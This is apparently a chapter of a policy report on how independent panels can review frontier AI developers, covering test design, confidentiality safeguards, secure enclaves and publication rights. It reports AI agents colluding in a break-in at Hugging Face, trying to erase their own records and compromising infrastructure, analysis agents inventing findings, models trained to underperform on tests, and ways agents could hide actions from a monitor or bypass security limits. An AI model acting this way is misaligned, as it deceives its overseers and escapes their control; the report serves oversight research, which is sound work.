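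METR's assignment could mislead in a different way. A finding that OpenAI's largest training run produced no serious misbehaviour would be weak evidence about smaller runs, which may use different methods and get less attention from staff. The largest run is still a sensible choice if reviewers can examine only one.

A panel can make its findings harder to misquote by putting the limits in the same sentence as the conclusion. For example, it could write "We found no serious misbehaviour in one training run" instead of making a general statement and listing the exceptions in an appendix. Reviewers should also pick their sample from a complete list of systems, so that the developer can't steer them towards its best-run project.

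### From evidence to a finding

If a developer claims its monitors catch at least 95% of serious misbehaviour by its AI agents, the panel should write down before testing what counts as serious, how many cases it will try and what result would count as a pass. Otherwise a sympathetic reviewer could see a result of 88% and decide that 85% was good enough. Deciding this in advance also protects the developer. If a reviewer tries 20 separate analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find a problem that isn't there.

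Reviewers should also control the method. Brundage and colleagues want them to define their own measures and criteria rather than confirm results on ones the company chose. A developer's own test cases contain the kinds of misbehaviour its staff have already thought of, so its monitors will probably do well on them. The November agreements are fairly good on this point, since METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines and Transluce can bring some of its own tests and tools.

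If the panel discovers that some agents run on a system with no monitor, it needs the freedom to investigate even though the question wasn't on its list. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A panel would be in a stronger position if its contract let it widen the scope whenever it could give a reason connected to the original claim.

This freedom seems to conflict with fixing the questions in advance, since a reviewer could keep searching until something bad turned up. To address this, the panel can label each finding as an answer to a planned question or a later discovery, and run a fresh test on any discovery before relying on it.

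A second team should repeat a sample of the work from the raw data without knowing the first team's conclusions. For this, the developer has to keep the same version of the model available, even after releasing a newer one. The second team should also use a different method where it can. If both teams used lie detectors trained on the same examples, they would probably miss the same unfamiliar lies.

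When the developer reviews the draft, it should have the right to correct factual errors, such as the panel mistaking a test system for a live one, but not to change the panel's judgement of how serious a weakness is. The panel can make this limit easier to enforce by asking for evidence with each correction and keeping a list of the changes it makes.

When panel members disagree, it is better to publish the majority's finding with the minority's reasons than to require all seven to agree, which would let any one member block a criticism or a reassurance. Disputes with the developer need a different procedure. Transluce, for example, can take its disputes with OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. This gets the complaint past the staff who made the original decision, but not to a neutral judge.

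The hardest case is a developer that refuses to provide evidence. Courts sometimes draw an adverse inference, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. A panel can do something similar, but more cautiously. Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers have a serious flaw, and 60% of those refuse to show the relevant records. Suppose 20% of the sound developers also refuse, because the records contain trade secrets. Then 120 flawed developers and 160 sound ones have refused, so about 43% of those that refused have the flaw. That is roughly double the 20% rate among all developers, but a developer that refuses is still more likely to be sound than not.

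The panel should therefore report the claim as unverified rather than false. It can learn more by offering a less intrusive alternative, such as having one reviewer read the records on site. A developer that also refuses this has a weaker excuse. The November terms fall short of an adverse inference, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, since Apollo can't easily tell whether OpenAI has another motive when it refuses on security grounds.

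### The Hugging Face inquiry as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together in a break-in at Hugging Face. Three outsiders from AI safety nonprofits investigated: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Their inquiry followed some of the procedures above but had to do without others.

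Six of the seven questions agreed beforehand resembled ones that METR had already published for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out three other questions on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to answer questions about training by searching the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, retraining the model without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

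The dates also limited the findings. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in erasing earlier entries from its own record during the period they examined, but they cannot rule out success later, when agents had gained more control of OpenAI's systems. A headline saying that the agents had failed to cover their tracks would therefore have been misleading.

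OpenAI originally allowed the researchers two days on its premises, then invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection may have left out agents that behaved differently. They received a much fuller set only on the last visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. They revised their report significantly after each return, and on the final visit learned that a term they had taken for a stage of a project was an agent's name. The report would have been much less reliable if they had published it after the planned two days. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but they had no right to return without an invitation.

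To check whether the final set was complete, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 messages between agents and searched the transcripts for the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any panel could use this kind of check when a developer chooses which records to hand over.

They had less control over the analysis. The AI agents that did much of the reading produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports.

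The choice of AI model was a further weakness. The analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. The researchers noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no specific case of it deliberately misleading them, but could not rule this out. If possible, a panel should not use a model to analyse an incident in which that model took part. The researchers could not have read everything by hand in six days, but a second team could have repeated part of the analysis with a different developer's model.

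The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI said they could not query the main model because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and its own researchers could not use it either. If so, the refusal is weak grounds for inferring that OpenAI was hiding something, because a company with nothing to hide might well have taken the same precaution.

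OpenAI published its own account on the same day as the outside report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's account ran to 37 pages and the outside report to 91. The two don't independently confirm each other, because OpenAI's account drew partly on the outsiders' work, and the outsiders neither saw it before publication nor had permission to check its claims as part of the inquiry.

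OpenAI also commented on the outside researchers' draft. In response, the researchers made corrections and changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. This went further than a right to correct facts, and readers have no list of changes to help them judge how much it mattered. The researchers disclosed in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future. They wrote that this concern had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

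Their honest admission is direct evidence that the wish for future access can influence reviewers who take no fee. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI's terms rather than the researchers. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after an air crash, and suggested a law to require this after sufficiently severe incidents. The board can investigate a crash without the airline's invitation, so its investigators have less need to stay on good terms with the airline.

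## How can a panel examine proprietary systems without leaking them?

Reviewers need deep access to find serious flaws, but they could leak anything they see. Developers cite this danger when they limit access. Mother Jones reports, for example, that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of security risks or to protect its intellectual property. Good protections against leaks weaken that excuse, because the developer then has to explain why those protections are not enough.

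### What is secret, and from whom

| Secret | Who would want it | Harm if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rivals, criminals, foreign governments | Others could run the model without paying for its development, and strip out its safeguards |
| Training methods | Rivals | Rivals could build an equally capable model sooner and more cheaply |
| Source code | Rivals, hackers | Rivals could copy the developer's tools, and hackers could look for weaknesses in them |
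| Unreleased plans | Rivals, investors | Rivals could time their own launches to spoil the developer's, and traders could profit unfairly |
| User data | Criminals, governments | Customers would lose their privacy and might face fraud or blackmail |
| Hazardous knowledge | Terrorists, cybercriminals | They could use a model's dangerous answers, or learn how to get past its filters |

Some of these secrets are much easier to carry away than others. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, and security staff may notice someone copying that much data over a network. A useful training method might fit in a sentence, and a reviewer could remember it without meaning to. Reviewers rarely need their own copy of the weights, and Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let them study a model's internals without one. Such interfaces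 can still leak a little, because a skilled reviewer may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

Secrets need protection for different lengths of time. A launch date stops being sensitive at launch, and a training method may be out of date within a year or two, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous indefinitely. A panel can therefore agree to guard hazardous knowledge permanently and commercial secrets for a fixed period.

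The hardest information to handle is both a trade secret and evidence about safety. For instance, a reward scheme that makes a model more productive may also teach it to hide its mistakes. Someone familiar with past dealings between developers and reviewers told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Reviewers cannot judge the danger without seeing the scheme, so the panel needs a secure way to examine such material.

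### How secrets escape

Outsiders can steal a secret, reviewers can expose it carelessly, and reviewers can carry what they have learned to a rival developer.

A review organisation may be easier to steal from than a developer, which can spend far more on security. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, and a flaw in an AI-written application switched off the login check. An intruder found the server, asked an agent for the key it used to reach a developer's public models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use models so heavily. The developer had also provided the credits free, with no spending limit.

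The intruder got no confidential material because the researcher had no access to any. In May, METR's separation of ordinary from sensitive data worked less well. A faulty feature on its website exposed a database of unpublished results at about the same time as hackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, were probing its public systems. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some data from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher reported the fault, and METR believes the hackers never discovered it. METR deserves credit for publishing the episode, but a developer could reasonably ask whether METR had stored other sensitive data in the wrong place.

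In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) lists everyday slips that it warns staff about, such as calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, conversations in poorly soundproofed rooms, and forecasts on prediction markets about matters they may have inside knowledge of. Reviewers can also reveal information by denying something. A reviewer who says "we don't have access to that model" about one developer's model but refuses to comment on another's has probably revealed which developer is a client. METR therefore puts new staff through mock questioning. It also gives every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

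Knowledge that reviewers carry to a rival developer is the hardest leak to detect, because they may pass it on without copying a file or realising that they have broken a rule. Charnock and colleagues warn that reviewers who work for several companies could inadvertently transfer tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use without writing it down. For example, a reviewer who has watched one developer abandon a training method after months of failure could save another developer those months just by looking doubtful when its staff propose the same method.

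Reviewers could leak proprietary information, but this risk is easy to exaggerate. Charnock and colleagues consider such leaks unlikely. Developers already accept a similar risk whenever an engineer leaves for a competitor, and the engineer usually knows far more than a reviewer would.

The table shows how far each protection would close these routes if everyone followed the rules.

| Protection | Theft by outsiders | Careless handling | Knowledge carried to a rival |
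|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement with liability | No | Partly | Partly |
| Professional sanctions | No | Partly | Partly |
| Clean team | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Splitting the work | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Ban on serving two developers at once | No | No | Partly |
| On-site work on company devices | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Escorts | No | Partly | No |
| Secure enclave or remote execution | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
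| AI tool that reads documents for the panel | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |

### Contracts, professional sanctions and the law

Reviewers who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) promise not to reveal certain information, and the developer can usually sue them for damages if they do. NDAs are already routine. METR (2026), for example, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard NDA.

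The threat of a lawsuit makes reviewers more careful, but a lawsuit cannot undo a leak, and a nonprofit of METR's size could never compensate Anthropic for stolen weights. Unlimited liability might even make panels less independent, because only large firms such as Accenture could afford the risk, and they are more likely than a small nonprofit to have other business with the developer. A more sensible approach is to cap liability at an amount the reviewers' insurance can cover and add measures that make leaks less likely.

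An NDA can also cover too much. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Reviewers are freer to publish if the contract lists the protected secrets instead of covering everything they learn.

Professional sanctions threaten a reviewer's career as well as their employer's money. A lawyer who betrays a client's secrets may lose their licence, but AI reviewers are not licensed. The accreditation that Brundage and colleagues propose would give them a similar credential, which an oversight body could revoke. This could deter an individual more than a lawsuit against their employer, because losing accreditation would still affect them in their next job. However, a developer might file complaints to punish a reviewer whose findings it disliked. The oversight body should therefore penalise the disclosure of protected information,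 never an unwelcome conclusion, and publish the reasons for its decisions.

A statute can impose a duty of confidentiality without negotiation. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act binds the European Commission, national regulators, the certification bodies that check some high-risk systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must respect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect that data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

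Article 78 protects trade secrets except in the cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest. A badly drafted NDA might lack this exception, which gives some legal cover to a reviewer who discloses that a developer is breaking the law.

The confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the EU AI Act would apply to outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a general-purpose model. It probably does not apply to a panel that a developer invites on its own initiative, because that panel is not applying the Act, so the panel and the developer would still need a contract. Article 78 sets no penalty of its own and relies on other EU and national law for enforcement.

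Limits on what data reviewers can see and keep could make a review less thorough. Reviewers who must justify each document as strictly necessary cannot browse for problems nobody suspects. Deleting the data early would stop a second team from repeating the analysis. A law written for review panels could instead let them leave the evidence in a sealed archive at the developer for a year or two.

### Limiting what each reviewer knows

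Companies planning a merger use clean teams to compare prices and customer lists that the two managements may not yet share. A review panel could similarly let two of its seven members study a secret training method. They would tell the others whether the evidence supports the developer's claim without explaining how the method works. Brundage and colleagues suggest a version of this in which part of the review team sees certain information on site, under a restrictive NDA.

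A panel can reduce the risk of a leak by giving fewer people access. If each reviewer had a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 7% with seven reviewers and about 2% with two. These figures are illustrative, but the risk falls roughly in proportion to the number of people with access.

The drawback is that five members must vote on evidence they have not seen. If both members of the clean team misunderstand the method, nobody else can correct them. The panel should therefore choose two people who are likely to disagree, such as a specialist who thinks the developer is careful and one who doubts it.

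Clean team members must also stay out of jobs in which they could use what they learned, at least until it is out of date. This is a lot to ask of researchers whose skills are in high demand. The restriction may also be unenforceable in California, where METR and most of the large American developers are based, because state law voids most contracts that stop people from changing jobs. A panel could instead keep departing members on its payroll for several months, though that would be expensive.

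If a panel splits the work, each reviewer sees only part of the evidence. METR does this internally. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they work with a private copy of METR's analysis code. Someone who broke into one researcher's account would get at most one project's secrets.

When reviewers split the work, they may fail to connect facts that look minor on their own. One reviewer may learn from training records that the developer rewards its AI agents for speed, while another hears from staff that engineers have stopped checking the agents' work. To reduce this risk, the lead reviewer should see every finding, even if they can't see all the secrets behind it.

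Barring reviewers from serving two developers at once can also keep knowledge from reaching a rival. Reuters found that Anthropic, OpenAI and evaluators were discussing such a ban in October 2026. OpenAI already imposes one on some contractors. Its *Professional Services Security Measures* forbids a subcontractor's assigned staff to provide similar services to another AI lab at the same time, unless OpenAI agrees in writing. The subcontractor must also confirm periodically that its list of assigned staff is accurate.

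This rule is reasonable for individuals but would be damaging for whole organisations. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an organisation-wide ban would force it to drop one. The ban would also hurt the public, because reviewers who know several developers can tell when one has unusually weak safeguards.

A ban on working for rival developers at the same time still lets a reviewer finish at one on Friday and start at another on Monday. A compulsory gap between reviews would help, but a three-month gap after each three-month review would cut a specialist's output from four reviews a year to two. Because the field has so few experts, a gap is probably worthwhile only for reviewers who have seen training methods or source code.

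### Working on the developer's premises

If reviewers work at the developer's offices on its devices, the evidence never reaches their own systems, so a mistake like METR's in May would expose nothing. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, rooms where visitors may read documents but not remove them, and logs of every file a visitor opens.

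METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They gave OpenAI their full report and published only a broad summary.

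The pilot is good evidence that a review can still be useful under strict physical security. But the arrangement suited the task, since two people were attacking one system that already ran on OpenAI's computers. It would suit a large panel less well, especially one that needed months of reading or its own specialised testing software. Follow-up is also harder. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, and after handing back their devices they would presumably have needed another visit to do so.

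Escorts can stop visitors from photographing a screen or opening the wrong door, but not from remembering what they see. An escort should wait outside the room during interviews so that employees can speak freely. Escorting one visitor throughout a three-week review takes about three weeks of work by the developer's staff, and a panel of seven working separately would need seven escorts.

Company devices also let the developer watch the reviewers. A log of every file and query helps trace a leak, but it shows the developer which parts of the company the reviewers suspect and which tests they are running. As a compromise, an outside body could hold the log and open it only if somebody alleges a leak.

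### Why the panel needs secrets of its own

A developer that sees a panel's tests can train its model to pass them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could train a model to perform below its real ability on particular tests, which would make a dangerous model look harmless, or to behave safely only during the tests.

The same thing can happen by accident. Reviewers usually send their questions through the developer's own interface, and if the company keeps the text, it may end up in the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models that one group of researchers examined. Suppose a model could answer half of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. It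 will score 65%, because it gets all of the memorised questions right and half of the others.

The usual protection for a panel's test questions is a contract that forbids the developer to store them. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that such contracts have long kept outside questions confidential. But reviewers have to take this on trust, because they cannot search the developer's systems for copies. A panel can therefore keep a reserve of questions that no model has seen, and treat any question sent through an ordinary interface as less reliable for later tests.

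Many proposals for secure access protect only the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives the example of a system that would let reviewers analyse a private model or its training data in many ways, but only after the developer had read and approved all their code. This would protect the developer's secrets but reveal the whole test to the developer in advance.

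A completely secret test is unfair to the developer, who cannot challenge questions they are not allowed to see. After the review, the panel can show the developer a few of the questions the model failed and then retire them. A neutral expert can check the rest. The panel can also publish a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the questions beforehand. This is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The developer could then be sure that nobody had rewritten the test after seeing the results.

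### Secure enclaves and remote execution

A secure enclave lets reviewers test a secret model with secret questions. It is a sealed environment inside a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Trask and colleagues describe a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate, so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's digital signature.
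2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. Anyone who inspects the memory from outside sees only scrambled data.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the reviewers each check that this matches the software they agreed to use.
4. The developer sends in the model and the reviewers send in their questions, both in encrypted form. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

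Either side's code may itself contain secrets, which makes it hard for the other side to approve. Trask and colleagues propose hiding the sensitive parts but restricting them to a list of basic operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The system is secure only if the software has no serious flaw and the chip's manufacturer does not conspire with the company that runs the computer.

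OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, ran a trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). They tested GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had made public in 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 as a stand-in for its own models, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The model and data were public, so the trial tested the method without protecting any real secrets. The reviewers could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

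In a more realistic trial in 2026, Google DeepMind supplied a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The unpublished questions came from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute. Staff at AVERI, the research institute where Brundage works, encrypted the MLCommons questions and evaluated the model's answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this the first such test in which both sides had something real to protect.

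Even so, enclaves have protected real secrets only on a small system. The trial ran Flash Lite, a lightweight model, on a single graphics processor. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many linked machines, and Trask and colleagues leave that scale for future work.

Even with the enclave, the reviewers had to trust Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud computers, and signed and verified the report stating which software was running. The team could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, because rewriting Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, which was reasonable for a first trial. A panel that suspected the developer of cheating should insist on another company's computers and an independent check of the software.

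Trask and colleagues put the extra computing needed to run an enclave at under 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. Enclaves may become less expensive if developers adopt the technology for their own reasons. Anthropic has explored similar tools to protect its model weights and its users' data, and NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that could inform voluntary standards.

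A more serious drawback is that reviewers get only the results they thought to ask for. They cannot open a puzzling file or question an engineer, so an enclave suits a fixed test much better than an open-ended investigation.

A trusted third party could do the same job without special chips. *TRUCE* (2024) describes an arrangement in which the third party would receive both the model and the questions and run the test itself. This could work for larger models, but the third party would hold several developers' most valuable secrets, making it an obvious target for thieves.

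Remote execution is a simpler method for studying data. Reviewers send a program to the developer's computers, which run it and return only the results. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers used private viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion without seeing it. But without an enclave, the developer can usually read the program and learn what the reviewers are looking for.

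### Asking an AI tool about secret documents

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. For example, a reviewer might ask whether any incident report from the past three months describes an agent evading its monitor. The AI would read the reports and answer "yes, three", without revealing names or technical details.

The main weakness is that reviewers cannot check the tool's answer against the documents, so they might believe a wrong one. The Hugging Face investigators could catch their AI agents' mistakes because they had the underlying records. A panel can at least measure the tool's accuracy by adding 50 invented reports with known answers and counting how many it gets right.

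Secrets can also leak through a series of harmless-looking answers. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 answers are enough to pick out one number from about a million. A reviewer could discover the size of a secret training run this way without asking for it directly. The developer could limit the number of questions, but reviewers would have fewer chances to follow up on surprising answers.

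For now, AI tools are probably most useful for selecting which documents a clean team should read. If a tool selects the wrong ones, the team will waste some time or miss a document, but the panel will not publish a finding based only on the tool's output.

### Checking training data that the developer will not hand over

OpenAI has promised its assessors access to some training data, ITPro reports. Suppose another developer refuses because its choice of training documents is a trade secret and some of them contain personal information. It claims to have removed every detailed laboratory protocol for dangerous pathogens from the billion documents it used to train a model.

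The panel could have two biologists divide a random sample of 3,000 documents and read them in a supervised room. At two minutes per document, each would need about 50 hours. If they found no protocols, they could be 95% confident that protocols made up less than 0.1% of the data. But 0.1% of a billion documents is a million, so the result would provide almost no evidence about the developer's claim. The biologists would also learn a lot about where the developer gets its data.

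A program running in an enclave could scan all billion documents and return only a count of those that look like protocols. To measure its accuracy, the biologists could add 200 protocols of their own. If it found 180 of them (90%) and the real data contained three similar protocols, the chance of missing all three would be 0.1%, provided the misses were independent. The program might miss protocols written in an unfamiliar style, and it could flag a harmless textbook as dangerous. Neither enclave trial involved anything on this scale.

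An AI tool could read the developer's data-filtering records and answer the biologists' questions. It might find that the filter had skipped a batch of scanned papers, which neither a small sample nor a simple count would reveal. But the biologists would have to accept this finding without verifying it themselves.

| Method | What the panel learns | What the developer exposes | What the panel exposes |
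|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a sample on site | What typical documents contain, but almost nothing about rare ones | Thousands of documents and the rough mix of sources | Very little |
| Scanning everything in an enclave | Roughly how many recognisable protocols remain | A count | Almost nothing |
| Questioning an AI tool | How the filter worked and where it may have failed | A little more with each answer | Its questions, unless the tool runs in an enclave |

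With any of these methods, the developer could cheat by showing the panel a cleaned copy of the data instead of the one it used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* discusses security devices that could verify some claims about training, but they would have to be in place before training began. More cheaply, the developer could give the panel a fingerprint of the data when training starts, and the panel could later compare it with the files it examines. Reviewers can also question a version of the model without safeguards. If it recites a protocol that the developer says it removed from the data, the claim is doubtful, although the model might have pieced the steps together from other sources.

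The panel would do best to run the scan first, then have the two biologists read only the documents it flags. If it flagged 400, each biologist could finish in about seven hours. They could discard the harmless textbooks and identify any real protocols while learning very little about the rest of the data.

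## What may the panel publish?

A panel that protects a developer's secrets during a review can still reveal them in its report, because the facts that show how risky a model is are sometimes facts a rival would want. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI's Astra model reportedly has a design that improves its performance but makes its reasoning steps less visible to humans. Rivals would like to know how the design works, and the public has reason to care about it because people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its reasoning.

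In that case, a panel could report that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, and by how much, without explaining the design. Other secrets are harder to separate from the safety finding. When OpenAI reviewed the outside report on the Hugging Face incident, it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved. Wijk and colleagues marked the cut and gave intellectual property as the reason. That context might have been useful to a rival, but it might also have helped readers work out why the model misbehaved.

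A right of redaction lets a developer remove only particular information from the panel's report, but editorial control also lets it rewrite the report, including the conclusions, or block it. Much of the argument over what panels may publish is about whether developers need editorial control to protect their secrets.

### Why each side wants the last word

Developers have good reasons to want to see a report before publication. They cannot take a secret back once rivals have read it, and reviewers may not recognise a secret because they don't know what rivals already know. For example, a reviewer might mention that a training run took eleven weeks, thinking this harmless, but a competitor that knew roughly how many chips the developer owned could then estimate the size of the run. Reports may also contain customers' data, which the developer has a duty to protect, or advice from its lawyers,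 which it has a strong legal reason to protect.

Reviewers also make mistakes. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, thought an agent's name was a stage of a project until their last visit. A false accusation could do a company lasting harm even if the panel later corrected it. OpenAI says it reviews outside assessments for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality.

A final check may also make a developer willing to show reviewers more. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic describes its approach as giving outside evaluators deep access in return for evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk. If the company could not stop a secret from being published, its lawyers would probably want to withhold it from the reviewers, and the panel would then find fewer flaws.

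The reviewers' case begins with the panel's purpose, which is to spare readers from relying on the developer's judgement. If the developer must approve the report, readers still depend on that judgement, but the report looks independent because it carries the reviewers' names. Even Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty, which Anthropic pays for reviews, told Reuters in a story carried by The Indian Express that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

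A developer with the right to approve publication could mislead the public without changing any report. Suppose it commissions ten reviews and blocks the two worst. The public sees eight favourable reports, all accurate, and does not know the other two exist.

The right can also affect a report before the developer invokes it. Reviewers who expect an objection may soften a sentence in the first draft, leaving no record of the change. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Hugging Face investigators admitted to feeling this kind of pressure.

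The developers' arguments justify letting them remove specific secrets and correct errors, but give little support for letting them approve the panel's conclusions. A rival gains almost nothing from learning that a model often hides its mistakes, for example. Some conclusions do reveal something dangerous, such as the exact wording that defeats a safety filter, but the panel can state these in general terms until the developer has fixed the problem.

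### The negotiations of October 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised reviewers this freedom before they negotiated the details. In September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

In private talks as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person familiar with them.

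Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to the evaluators it already knew that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

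Neither reply fully contradicts what the two people said. Anthropic objected to a description of "all" its discussions, which could still be true of some, and it openly kept approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI denied what it was said to be seeking in October, but four months earlier its communications and legal staff had insisted on approving METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. The sources were anonymous and may have had reason to embarrass the companies, but the replies make their account more believable.

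On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, according to Infobae. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, but may not reveal the redacted content.

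These terms are close to what the reviewers' side had asked for, but Anthropic has given them only to METR so far. Reuters reports that evaluators in the second of Anthropic's three tiers will also be able to publish without approval and challenge redactions. SecureBio, in the first tier, still needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review.

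It is reasonable for Anthropic to be more careful with new reviewers, but it could show them fewer secrets instead of restricting what they publish. They would then have less to leak. Readers also have the least reason to trust reviewers with no public record, and requiring approval before they publish makes that record harder to build.

### What different agreements allow

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under the older terms, testers could use their work for research and academic publication if they did so non-commercially, disclosed no confidential information without permission, and submitted the text for OpenAI's written approval.

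The agreement defined confidential information very broadly. The definition covered any model or version of a model that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date, its outputs, and anything testers discovered by using it. A tester who found a serious fault in an early version might therefore still need permission to describe the fault after the finished model went on sale, because OpenAI had never released the early version. The terms of the agreement were also confidential, so testers might need permission even to explain the limits they worked under.

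Under one excerpt, confidentiality ended two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Publication that late has some value to historians, but a warning about a model is much less useful after two years. The exception could also cover most of what matters, since companies treat many of their training methods as trade secrets.

OpenAI described the same system in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute. Evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model, but needed approval to publish results from before its release. OpenAI had the final say over which parts of their reports appeared in its system cards. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI described more liberal terms and said it had committed in advance to reproducing an independent report without redactions. However, it preferred not to name the evaluators, so readers cannot confirm this with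 them.

OpenAI has approved critical and technical work under these contracts, so requiring its approval does not always suppress research. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after its review. But readers cannot tell from this list how many other reports OpenAI rejected or changed.

The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026 had stricter terms in one respect. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The Straits Times reports that the reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, could not independently disclose those redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. The reviewers found a technique that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and a possible way for OpenAI's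 Codex programming agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions.

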